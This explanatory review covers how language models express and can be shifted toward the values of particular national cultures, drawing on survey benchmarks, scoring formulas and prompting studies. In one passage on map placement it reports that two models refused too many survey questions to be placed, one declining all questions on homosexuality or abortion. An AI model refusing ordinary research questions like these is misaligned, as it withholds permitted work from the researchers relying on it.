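# Aligning language models with a culture's values by using what the models already know about cultures

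## What is cultural-value alignment, and how is it measured?

Cultural-value alignment means getting a language model to answer questions about values as a particular population, called the target culture, would. Such questions include whether divorce is justifiable and how much children should obey. In most studies the target culture is a country, mainly because surveys of people's values report results by country. Some researchers have defined it by language instead, but Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* that Arabic, Spanish and English each span many countries whose values differ.

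A model also answers such questions when the prompt names no culture. These default answers tend to be closer to the views of people in rich Western countries than to those of people elsewhere. But the models' training text also contains a great deal about Nigeria, Jordan and Thailand, and several methods try to use the knowledge the models gained from it without gathering new judgments from people in each country.

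### Language models and preference data

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. A prompt is the text a user or developer gives the model, and the model answers by continuing it. If the prompt includes a few worked examples, the model will usually follow their pattern, which is called in-context learning. This doesn't change the weights, so the effect disappears when the prompt is removed. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on selected examples that changes the weights, so its effect persists across prompts.

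After its first training, a language model can continue a text, but the continuation may not be useful or decent. Developers usually address this with preference data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those marks, then adjust the language model toward answers that the second model rates highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but doesn't need the second model.

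RLHF and DPO both need many comparisons between answers, and these reflect the preferences of the people who make them. Those people were mostly North Americans working in English for the Anthropic model in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). In *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024) observe that neither method makes specific allowance for cultural diversity, and that outside data for training on a culture are often scarce, especially for cultures already underrepresented in existing data. To make a Bolivian or Zimbabwean version of a model this way, a developer would have to recruit Bolivians or Zimbabweans to judge large numbers of answers.

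### Surveys as the human reference

Checking whether a model answers like Kenyans requires data on Kenyans' own answers. Most studies get such data from the World Values Survey (WVS), which has run in waves since 1981 and, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*, has covered over 120 countries. It asks about topics such as religion, family, trust, politics and work, and nearly all its questions have a fixed list of answers. Studies usually use the seventh wave, which had 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*.

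The seventh wave's fieldwork reached the United States in the spring of 2017, China in the second half of 2018 and India only in the summer of 2023, so "a country's values" in this literature means survey answers that are some years old, and older for some countries than for others. An eighth wave began in January 2024 and is planned to finish in 2026. The seventh is still the working standard. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, used it to judge three models that were publicly available in early 2026.

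The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel turned the survey into a map. Its vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and, in the account that accompanies World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), mostly reflects how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which go with high individual autonomy. Ten survey items fix a country's position:

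- happiness
- trust in other people
- respect for authority
- having signed a petition
- the importance of God
- whether homosexuality is justifiable
- whether abortion is justifiable
- national pride
- an index of post-materialist priorities
- an index of autonomy

Inglehart and Welzel report that the two axes capture more than 70 percent of the variation between countries on these items. In Tao and colleagues' reconstruction, the axes capture only 39 percent of the variation among individual respondents. The map therefore summarizes differences between national averages fairly well, but it is a poor guide to any one person's values.

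An older framework comes from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who began with a worldwide survey of IBM employees between 1967 and 1973. It now has six dimensions, including individualism and power distance (how far people accept hierarchy), each scored from roughly 0 to 100 in Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture*. The matching questionnaire has 24 questions, and the conditions of use in Hofstede's *Values Survey Module* limit it to comparing matched samples from two or more societies, which rules out comparing individuals. A chatbot is not a sample of people from a society, so researchers who give it this questionnaire are using the questions more than they are running the survey.

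Durmus and colleagues built the GlobalOpinionQA dataset to test models. It has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the WVS, and gives the share of each country's respondents who picked each option. A model's probabilities for the options can therefore be compared with the full distribution of a country's answers. If 60 percent of a country's respondents agree with a statement and 40 percent disagree, a model matches them perfectly only if it gives "agree" a probability of 60 percent and "disagree" 40 percent. Durmus and colleagues score each question as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and average the scores over the questions.

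### Three measures of closeness

Most later work uses simpler measures. The simplest is the share of questions on which the model picks the majority answer, meaning the option chosen by the most respondents in a country, even if fewer than half chose it. This measure ignores how far the model's answer is from the majority answer. If the majority answer is "agree strongly", a model that answers "agree" scores zero on that question, just like a model that answers "disagree strongly".

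The cultural alignment score does take the size of a miss into account. Xu and colleagues define it as

S = (1 − √(Σ(aᵢ − rᵢ)²) / D) × 100

where aᵢ is the number of the country's majority answer to question i, rᵢ is the number of the model's answer, and D is the largest distance that the answer scales allow. A score of 100 means that the model gave the majority answer every time.

For example, suppose a survey has three questions with options numbered 1 to 4. The country's majority answers are 1, 2 and 4, and the model answers 2, 2 and 2, so its answers are off by 1, 0 and 2 points. The squares of these differences add up to 5, and the square root of 5 is 2.24. Being off by the full 3 points on every question would give √27, or 5.20, so S = (1 − 2.24/5.20) × 100, which is about 57. On the simpler measure, the model matches one answer in three.

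Now suppose another model answers 1, 2 and 1. It matches two of the three answers, twice as many as the first model, but its one miss is the largest possible, three points. Its alignment score is only 42 because the score squares each miss, so one miss of three points counts as much as nine misses of one point. The two measures can therefore rank the same pair of models in opposite orders, and it matters which one a study reports.

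The alignment score also favors models that answer near the middle of the scale. A model that answers 2 to every four-point question never misses by more than two points, so it scores at least 33 for any country. Actual scores fall in a narrow range well above that. When Xu and colleagues named the country in the prompt, the scores of Llama 3, a small open model from Meta, ranged from about 60 for Kenya to 73 for Canada across 18 countries. A difference of a few points is therefore a substantial part of the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring countries.

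Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, found a similar problem with Hofstede's questionnaire. They told ten models to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries, and the answers for all the countries clustered near the middle of almost every dimension. India had the lowest raw error, but only because its real scores lie near the world average. To correct for this, they divided each country's real distance from that average by the models' error for that country. The United States had the highest ratio, 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13. Every prompt named a country, so the study tested how well models imitate a culture and gives little evidence about the values they express by default.

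The remaining measure, cultural map distance, comes from Tao and colleagues. They put the ten map questions to a model, standardize its answers with the survey's own averages and spreads, and apply the same weighting of answers that produces the countries' coordinates. They repeat this for ten wordings of the prompt and average the results. That gives the model a point on the map, and the measure is the straight-line distance from there to the country:

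d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

A smaller distance means a closer match, unlike the alignment score, where higher is closer. GPT-4o's default answers lie 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Because this measure reduces ten answers to two numbers, a model's errors on several questions can cancel out, giving it the same position as the country despite those errors.

### The Western default

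Durmus and colleagues provided some early evidence by giving their model the GlobalOpinionQA questions exactly as the surveys had worded them, with no country in the prompt. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, though, its answers were more lopsided than those of any population. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent. In the surveys, 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy.

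The mostly English training text and the mostly North American feedback are the obvious possible causes. Durmus and colleagues also compared different amounts of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. This is weak evidence against the feedback being the cause, at least for this model.

Newer work finds the same lean, so the evidence doesn't rest on a single model from 2023. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) tried to place twelve models by American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers on the Inglehart-Welzel map. Two models refused too many questions to be placed, and one of them would not answer questions on homosexuality or abortion under any wording. The other ten, including all four Chinese models, landed in the self-expression half of the map. Their positions on the vertical axis,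 which runs from traditional to secular values, varied widely, from −1.72 to 3.96. Sharing half a map is a less specific finding than being close to a particular country, and the exact positions are unreliable because changing only the tone of the prompt could move a model by up to 2.4 units.

Jeripity Venkata studied advice instead of survey answers. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were given ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or a career that one's parents oppose, on behalf of users from ten countries. Two other language models rated each piece of advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the ratings with WVS answers on related topics, rescaled to the same range. The advice was more individualist than the local survey answers by 0.76 points on average and by 1.85 for Nigeria. For Japan, the advice was more collectivist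 than the survey answers.

The direction of that result is more convincing than its size. Nearly two thirds of the prompts named the user's country, so the result only partly tests default answers. Ratings of advice about an unhappy marriage also measure something different from a national average on the acceptability of divorce, even after rescaling. And Germany, which is not unusually collectivist, has a gap of 0.68, not far below India's 0.82. Some of the average gap may come from how the two scales line up.

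Other kinds of test give similar results. *CCD-Bench* (2025) asked 17 models to choose among answers that were each valid in some culture, and all 17 favored those of Northern and Western Europe, especially the Nordic and Germanic ones. Although this default is supposedly individualist, the models often justified their choices by appealing to collective responsibility. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared free writing with multiple choice in three open models. When the prompt stated no cultural norm, the gap in favor of Anglophone norms was 22 to 26 points in free writing and about −1 to 11 in multiple choice. Surveys are multiple choice, so scores based on them may understate how strong the default is in ordinary use.

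### What each method takes from outside the model

Methods for shifting a model away from its default values fall into five families. The most useful distinction between them is how much outside information about the target culture each one needs.

| Family | How it works | What it takes from outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cultural prompting | The prompt tells the model to answer as a person from a named country | The country's name |
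| In-context learning | The prompt contains demonstrations: survey statements completed with the country's answers | Some survey answers |
| Training on the model's own answers | Developers fine-tune the model on answers it gave as a person from the country | The country's name and survey questions without answers |
| Persona panel | Several prompts each describe one group within the country, and the researcher combines the answers | Statistics from individual survey records |
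| Steering vector | The researcher adds a direction to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text | At least the country's name; survey questions or answers in some versions |

Methods differ greatly in how much outside information they use about a country. Xu and colleagues start their training method from 260 WVS questions with the answers left out, so the only outside information it gets about a country is the name. The in-context method they compare it with finds the five survey questions most similar to the test question and adds the country's real answers to the prompt. If the in-context method scores higher for Thailand, part of the reason may be that its prompt included five real answers from Thailand. A persona panel needs even more detailed data, taken from the records of individual respondents, because published national averages do not show how answers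 vary with age, education or religion.

None of these methods requires people in the target country to provide new preference data by comparing pairs of chatbot answers, but they still rely on survey data. The survey answers in a demonstration come from interviews with thousands of people. Cultural prompting needs only a country's name, but checking whether it worked requires a survey. Senegal and Nepal, for example, are missing from both the seventh wave of the WVS and its European counterpart. A model can be prompted to answer as a person from Senegal, but neither dataset has Senegalese answers to check the result against.

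## What do models know about cultures that their default answers do not show?

OpenAI's GPT-4o answers "orange" when asked in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, but "green" when asked what color a pumpkin is in Japan. Most Japanese pumpkins are green. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that a model can have knowledge about a culture and still not use it.

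Methods that rely on a model's existing knowledge assume that the model has already learned a culture's values, such as roughly what Jordanians think about divorce, and that the right prompt or adjustment will bring them out. The evidence that models have knowledge that can be brought out this way is good for facts and weaker for values.

### The explicit-implicit gap

Veselovsky and colleagues asked seven models questions in English or a local language (Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali), with or without an opening sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The questions covered common names, large cities, food, customs and laws, and usually offered one American answer and one local answer. One question asked for the most common alcoholic drink "around here", with rakı and whiskey as the options.

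The explicit-implicit gap is the difference between a model's score when the prompt names the country and its score when only the language hints at it. Veselovsky and colleagues calculated it as

gap = score in English with the country named − score in the local language with no country named

The gap was usually above 10 percentage points. It reached 68 points for Bengali on Aya-8b, a small model built to be multilingual. Larger models had smaller gaps. The gap was 22 points for Google's Gemma2-27b and 35 for Gemma2-9b, and it was 20 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 37 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

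With only two options, a model could score well by avoiding the American answer. Veselovsky and colleagues therefore also tried five options, each from a different culture, so that random guessing would score 20 percent. Naming the country raised Gemma2-9b's score from 29 to 91 percent for Russia and from 29 to 84 percent for Turkey. The model had specific knowledge about these countries that it wasn't using when the country wasn't named.

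The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because some questions, such as "In which city do I most likely live?", have no right answer until the model knows the user's country. Naming the country raised Gemma2-9b's score on the city questions from 43 to 100 percent, but only from 75 to 86 percent on questions from CulturalBench, an existing test of cultural knowledge. GPT-4o reasonably refused to answer 64 percent of the city questions when the prompt gave no cultural context.

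Gemma2-9b gave the American answer to 60 percent of the questions when the prompt named no country and to 90 percent when it named the United States. The figures for France were the same. If the model had answered as if every user were American, it would have scored far above 60 percent on the American answers even when the prompt named no country. Part of the gap therefore comes from uncertainty about the user's country.

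A small hint can remove much of that uncertainty. When Veselovsky and colleagues put a single word at the start of the prompt, such as "borscht", "ruble" or "Moscow" for Russia, the gap fell sharply in every model and language. Steering vectors achieved part of this effect without changing the prompt. But naming the country also made the models' free writing more uniform and, as judged by GPT-4o, more stereotyped.

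### Questions that name no place

People rarely mention their country when they ask a chatbot a question. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) introduced a dataset called LocQA to test which country models assume. It has 44 questions, such as "What is the emergency phone number?", in 12 languages, with correct answers for 49 places. The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

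In the 11 languages other than English, the 32 models included the American answer in 50 percent of their responses on average. Some of these matches are coincidences, since other countries share some American answers. Mor-Lan and colleagues calculated that coincidence would account for matches in 26 percent of responses, which leaves a bias toward American answers of 24 percentage points. This bias ranged from about zero for the open model Falcon 3 to 42 points for xAI's Grok 4.

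The models often used their local knowledge in these tests, and the bias mostly consisted of adding the American answer to the local one. In 17.5 percent of responses, a model gave the correct local answer and added the American one without being asked. In 6.5 percent, it gave only the American answer, for example by dating "the constitution" to 1787 in reply to a question in French. In another 8.7 percent, several countries share the language and the model chose an answer that also holds in the United States, such as 911 as the emergency number in Spanish, which is right for Mexico and wrong for Spain.

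Mor-Lan and colleagues traced some of this tendency to instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. In every model family they compared, the tuned version had a stronger American bias than the original. Tuned models list more possible answers, and the extra answer is often the American one. An earlier study by Durmus and colleagues found no strong effect of RLHF on whose opinions a model expressed, but it tested only one developer's model and examined opinions rather than facts.

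Language is also a poor guide to country because many countries share a language. In Spanish, the models favored answers for Spain, Mexico and Argentina over those for Honduras and Bolivia. Across languages, they generally favored places with more speakers. Better models will not necessarily fix the bias toward American answers. When the prompt named the place, more accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were American answers.

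### Does the local language help?

Even if a local language is a weak hint about the user's country, it may help a model recall what it learned in that language. For example, a model may have learned about Greek law mainly from Greek text and so recall it better in Greek. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Masked Advantage* with about 80 models and 13 languages. Their prompts for questions about local culture always named the country, so only the language varied.

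A simple comparison of scores would be misleading, because most models understand English better than they understand Greek. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this with a difference-in-differences design, which compares two gaps:

- GlobalGap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on questions that need no local knowledge
- LocalGap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on questions about the local culture
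- KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

GlobalGap measures how much worse the model handles the language in general. Subtracting it from LocalGap should leave any advantage the language gives in recalling local knowledge. Because the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, Zhang and colleagues estimated ability with the Rasch model from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

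Here θ is the model's ability on a given set of questions in a given language, and b is the difficulty of the question. The average GlobalGap was −0.79. With a gap of that size, a model with a 70 percent chance of answering a question correctly in English would have about a 51 percent chance in the local language.

For Telugu and Nepali, which have the least training text, the average GlobalGap was −1.22 and the average LocalGap was −0.27, so the KnowledgeGap was −0.27 − (−1.22) = +0.95. Models still answered questions about the local culture slightly better in English than in the local language, but the difference was much smaller than their general command of the local language would predict. KnowledgeGap was positive in 98 percent of model-language combinations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that local languages usually give better access to local knowledge, but that models' weak proficiency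 in them hides this advantage. The advantage was visible even without correcting for proficiency in Chinese and French, and in most languages for the leading commercial models.

Translation could produce some of the same pattern. The general questions come from an English test that others had translated into the local languages, while the cultural questions were written in the local languages and Zhang and colleagues had them translated into English. If translation makes questions even slightly harder, the general questions will be harder in the local languages and the cultural questions harder in English. KnowledgeGap will then be positive whether or not the local language helps recall. Native speakers checked the English versions of the cultural questions and removed poor ones, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

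### Facts, predictions and expressed values

Knowing facts about a country, predicting what its people value, and expressing those values are separate abilities. A model could know thousands of facts about Turkey, such as what rakı is and which number to call in an emergency, without knowing whether most Turks think divorce is justifiable. A model might also correctly predict that most people in a country consider God very important, and still give a secular answer when told to respond as one of them.

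Veselovsky et al., Mor-Lan et al. and Zhang et al. all tested factual knowledge, though a few of their questions concern customs. Mor-Lan et al. say they did not test values or moral norms. Tests of default answers on the World Values Survey measure the values a model expresses, so a Western answer doesn't show how the model would predict Jordanians to answer.

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, offer an explanation for why the values a model expresses can differ from the values it knows about. They argue that a model has no single set of values of its own because it learns from texts by people with many different values. They describe it as a "superposition" of perspectives, using the quantum mechanics term for a system that is in several states until someone measures it. Every prompt, even one that names no culture,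 brings out one of these perspectives.

To test the idea, the researchers gave an early version of ChatGPT questionnaires on personal and cultural values, varying the context in ways that should not affect the answers. In one experiment, the model first had a short conversation about chess, grammar or jokes. In another, the question appeared inside computer code. Both changes significantly shifted the model's scores on all ten personal values and all six of Hofstede's cultural dimensions. For example, a conversation about jokes produced higher scores for indulgence than one about grammar. An encyclopedia paragraph about a style of music also shifted most of the scores.

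These results support the premise that a model can express values other than its default ones. But if a paragraph about jazz can change the values a model expresses, then a change after the prompt names Nigeria does not prove that the model used knowledge about Nigeria. Researchers also have to check whether the answers moved toward those of Nigerians.

### Can models predict what people in a country value?

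Ramezani and Xu (2023) ran an early direct test in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*. They gave GPT-3 pairs of sentences such as "In [country] getting a divorce is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never", and compared the probabilities of the two endings. They repeated this with five pairs of moral terms and averaged the results. Across 19 topics and 55 countries in the World Values Survey, the scores correlated at 0.41 with people's average answers (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). The correlation was 0.50 on a smaller Pew survey, and it rose to 0.66 when GPT-3 answered multiple-choice questions instead.

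These correlations combine differences between topics with differences between countries. A model would get a positive score just by rating violence as less acceptable than divorce in every country, since people everywhere object more to violence. GPT-3 also did better for rich Western countries than for others. Its answers elsewhere seem to reflect stereotypes more than knowledge, because it rated wife-beating and political violence as more acceptable than survey respondents there did.

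Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, applied much the same method to about 20 models, with erratic results. On the World Values Survey, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.44, while the much larger Llama 3.3 had 0.04 and Llama 2 had −0.33. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have known almost nothing about moral differences, so the method probably failed to bring out what it knew. GPT-4o did much better, but Mohammadi and colleagues asked it for a numerical rating because they could not see its probabilities.

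Newer models describe countries' values fairly well in broad terms when asked more directly. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, how answers to the ten cultural map questions would be distributed in each of 40 countries. The models generally placed countries close to their most recent surveyed positions, but their estimates were several years out of date and they described change poorly. They captured only part of the movement since about 1999, added movement where there had been little, and rarely reproduced a country's reversal of direction.

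World Values Survey results are relatively easy for a model to predict because they are public and people have written about them for decades. A model may have been trained on text that describes Sweden as secular and individualistic, yet be unable to predict how Swedes would judge a less discussed issue. GPT-3 could reproduce sentences from Pew's website, but Ramezani and Xu found that the model's country rankings did not match Pew's data.

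Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested models on less familiar data. In a recent survey, more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 ordinary behaviors were in 10 situations each. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, estimated each society's average ratings. The differences they predicted between societies were less than half as large as the real ones. For a typical scenario, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33.

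The models did best on kissing and flirting, and poorly on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgar behavior. Asking in the local language helped a little, but no model recovered the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that models outperformed nearly all individual people at estimating everyday norms within a single society, so their weakness is in estimating how norms differ between societies.

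Eriksson and colleagues could not tell whether the models lacked the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out. Their result is still the most serious evidence against the premise, because the models were among the best available and the prompts named the society and asked directly for a prediction. When the prompts did not name a society, each model's default answers were closest, or second closest, to its own predictions for the United States, but not especially close to what Americans had said.

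### From prediction to expression

Even an accurate prediction may not affect how a model answers. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared two prompts, using 101 World Values Survey questions and 13 combinations of country and language, in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. One prompt told the model to answer as if it were from the country, and the other asked how it thought someone from there would answer. They measured how far each prompt moved the answer from the model's default toward the survey responses, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible distance.

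| Model | Answering as a person from the country | Predicting how a person from the country would answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

Three of the four models came closer to the survey when predicting than when answering in character. The gap was largest for GPT-5.4, so its in-character answers left out some of what it could predict about a country. Translating the question without naming a country barely helped, with changes between −0.034 and 0.012. The language of the prompt therefore seems to be an even weaker hint for values than for facts.

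The improvements are modest. GPT-5.4's average distance from the survey fell from 0.343 to 0.270 when it predicted survey responses. The remaining distance somewhat overstates the model's lack of knowledge, because it had to pick one option and a single answer cannot match a divided population. The models improved most on religion but often failed on trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported.

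Models show a similar gap between choosing an answer and giving advice. *The Culture Within* tested three open models on documented everyday norms from 75 countries, such as the Indonesian custom of not opening a gift in front of the giver. With the country named, the models chose the customary behavior from two options 76 to 87 percent of the time. When they wrote advice freely, only 58 to 75 percent of it fit the custom. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B each recognized a taboo but failed to act on that knowledge more than 48 percent of the time.

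*The Culture Within* also contains the clearest demonstration that a model can keep knowledge it isn't using. The researchers named the country but added a false norm, for instance that Indonesians open gifts immediately. The share of advice that fitted the real custom fell to between 16 and 43 percent. They then blocked the later parts of the model's computation from drawing on the false sentence. In a smaller sample, this raised the share of fitting advice from 18 to 58 percent in Llama 3.1 and from 14 to 67 percent in Gemma 3, almost exactly the same as when no false norm was stated.

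That experiment shows a false statement overriding knowledge, but the evidence that a Western default hides knowledge is less direct. *The Culture Within* found that naming the United States changed the models' internal activations less than naming any other country did, as if the United States were already the default. The more a country's name changed the activations, the more it improved the advice, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 across countries. Countries with similar answers in the World Values Survey also tended to have similar activations, but those correlations were only 0.28 to 0.52.

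Models do lack some knowledge about cultures, more about some than others. In the taboo study, they knew more about the taboos of English-speaking, Protestant, Catholic and Confucian societies than about those of Orthodox Europe and of West and South Asia. A better prompt can help less for those regions because the models have less knowledge to draw on.

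## How much does naming the country in the prompt help?

Cultural prompting, or telling a model to answer as someone from a named country, is the simplest way to use what the model knows about that country. It requires no training or access to the model's weights. It helps most when the country's values are far from the model's default answers, and it can move the answers further from those values when the two are already close.

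### The original test

Tao and colleagues published the best-known test in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024. They asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (May 2020) to GPT-4o (May 2024), the ten questions used to build the Inglehart-Welzel map. Each model answered first as an average human being, with no country named, and then again for each of 107 countries and territories, with a prompt opening such as "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand".

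The rest of the prompt contained the survey question and instructions to reply with only a number or an option. Tao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, to zero so that each prompt would produce the model's most likely answer. Their ten wordings replaced "average human being" with near-synonyms such as "typical person" and "individual". They tested GPT-3 with only one wording because OpenAI withdrew the model before they could try the others. The table gives average distances on the cultural map, where the countries' own positions come from surveys between 2005 and 2022.

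| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Share of countries with a closer match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Naming the country reduced the average distance by 35 to 39 percent in the three newer models, but by only 12 percent in GPT-3 and 16 percent in GPT-3.5-turbo. The share of countries with a closer match is a poor measure of the size of the gain. GPT-3 improved for about as many countries as GPT-4-turbo, but by much less. GPT-4o had the smallest average distance with the country named, but it improved for the smallest share of countries.

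Even GPT-4o's remaining average distance of 1.57 is large, about the same as the distance between its default position and Uruguay. Results also differ greatly between countries. The distance for Jordan, which had been the farthest country from GPT-4o's default, fell from 4.10 to 0.36.

### Why some countries end up farther away

These are the five places where naming the country did the most damage to GPT-4o's match:

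| Country or territory | Distance, not named | Distance, named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |

Four of the five started within 0.6 of the default, which partly explains their loss. A model that starts 0.20 from Finland can improve by at most 0.20, but it can get worse by far more. If GPT-4o misses a typical country by about 1.57 when the prompt names it, naming the country will tend to reduce the error for countries that start farther away than that and increase it for those that start closer.

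GPT-4o's original closeness to Finland was probably also partly luck. With 107 countries on the map, a few are likely to be near any model's default position, and errors on different questions can cancel out. GPT-4o's ten default answers may not have matched Finnish answers especially well, in which case almost any change to them would have moved it further from Finland.

Neither point explains why the model moved so far. It started 0.20 from Finland and ended 2.43 away, so it moved at least 2.23 units. Taiwan is even harder to explain, because the model started 2.40 away and had plenty of room to improve. If GPT-4o had moved straight toward Taiwan and overshot, it would have traveled more than six units, farther than its default position is from any country in the study. The model more likely moved in the wrong direction.

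One possible reason is that a country's name brings out its reputation. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) distinguishes between moving toward a country's measured attitudes and moving toward what people say about the country. The two can differ a lot. In 2005 research that the paper cites, people largely agreed about the character of various nations, but their ratings did not match the average personality traits measured there. A model trained on what people write could easily learn the same reputations. Even a crude picture of a religious society may be much more accurate than the default for Jordan, while a crude picture of Finland may be less accurate than the answers it replaces.

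The answer format may add to the problem. The trust question, for example, has two options: most people can be trusted, or one has to be very careful. If 60 percent of a country's people choose the first, the national average falls between the two, but a model that always gives the same answer scores at one end. A prompt that flips one or two such answers can shift the model a long way on the map. Averaging over ten wordings reduces this effect only if the wordings produce different answers.

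The distances for individual countries are also imprecise. Nguyen and Ahmad tested GPT-4o without naming countries and found that, on six of the ten questions, random variation and changes of wording together had a larger effect than the typical difference between models. A change of tone could cause a shift of 2.4 units, which is about the size of Finland's loss but well below Jordan's gain of 3.74 units. Tao and colleagues' ten wordings all had the same neutral tone, so their averages do not account for changes in tone.

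A different questionnaire gives a similar pattern. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, put Hofstede's 24 questions to six models, including GPT-5 and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and compared the results with Hofstede's scores for the United States and China. When the questions were in English and named no country, the models were off by an average of 18.2 points per dimension for the United States and 37.5 for China. Naming China reduced the average error for China to 26.3, but naming the United States slightly increased the error for the United States, to 19.0.

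However, two of the six models did not start out close to the United States, and naming it reduced their distance from it by an average of 33.6 percent. The starting distance therefore seems to matter more than which country the prompt names. Luther and Brown also found limits to prompting, as both DeepSeek models remained closer to the United States than to China even when the prompt named China.

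Other comparisons gave mixed results. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) tested eight models on six countries and found that cultural prompting reduced the total distance for seven of the models. The exception, Llama 3.1, moved away from the named country in five of six cases, and its total distance rose by 27 percent. Two other models seem to have overshot. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared American and Chinese models on two questionnaires. On World Values Survey questions, personas (descriptions of a person for the model to play) were better on average at moving a model toward people from the other country than toward people from its own. On a questionnaire about moral concerns, the opposite was true. Whether naming a country helps can therefore depend on the questions as well as the model.

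### Reasoning like an anthropologist

Asking a model to answer as an "average human being" from Egypt doesn't specify the person's age, class or home town. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) gave models more detail by describing real survey respondents. A typical persona was a married 46-year-old man from Fayoum, Egypt, with higher education, who considered himself lower middle class. They then tried to improve the answers with anthropological prompting, which makes the model reason about the persona before choosing an answer.

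The prompt starts with seven considerations adapted from anthropology:

- members of a group and outsiders understand the same question differently
- origin, language, home and family ties affect a person's answers
- so do personal values and experience
- so do income, wealth and class
- no culture is better than another
- age and place matter
- people respond to the exact phrasing of a question

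The description of the respondent comes next, followed by an instruction to write one paragraph of reasoning based on the seven considerations and then give the number of a single answer.

AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of individual respondents, a harder test than matching a national average. They used 30 questions from the World Values Survey and 303 pairs of respondents, each made up of an Egyptian and an American of the same sex, age, class, education and marital status. They left out any question that both members of a pair had answered the same way, so the scores cover only cases where the two differed.

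Their hard score is the share of answers that match exactly. The soft score gives partial credit on ordered scales:

credit = 1 − |model's answer − respondent's answer| / (number of options − 1)

On a four-point scale, an answer that is one point off therefore earns two thirds of the credit.

| GPT-3.5, questions in English | Soft score | Hard score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Egypt, ordinary persona | 48.3 | 24.4 |
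| Egypt, anthropological prompt | 51.0 | 28.4 |

The anthropological prompt scored higher even though it had only one attempt, while the ordinary persona's answer was the majority choice from five. It also made the scores more even across social classes and education levels. With ordinary personas, the models had matched the answers of richer and better educated people more closely.

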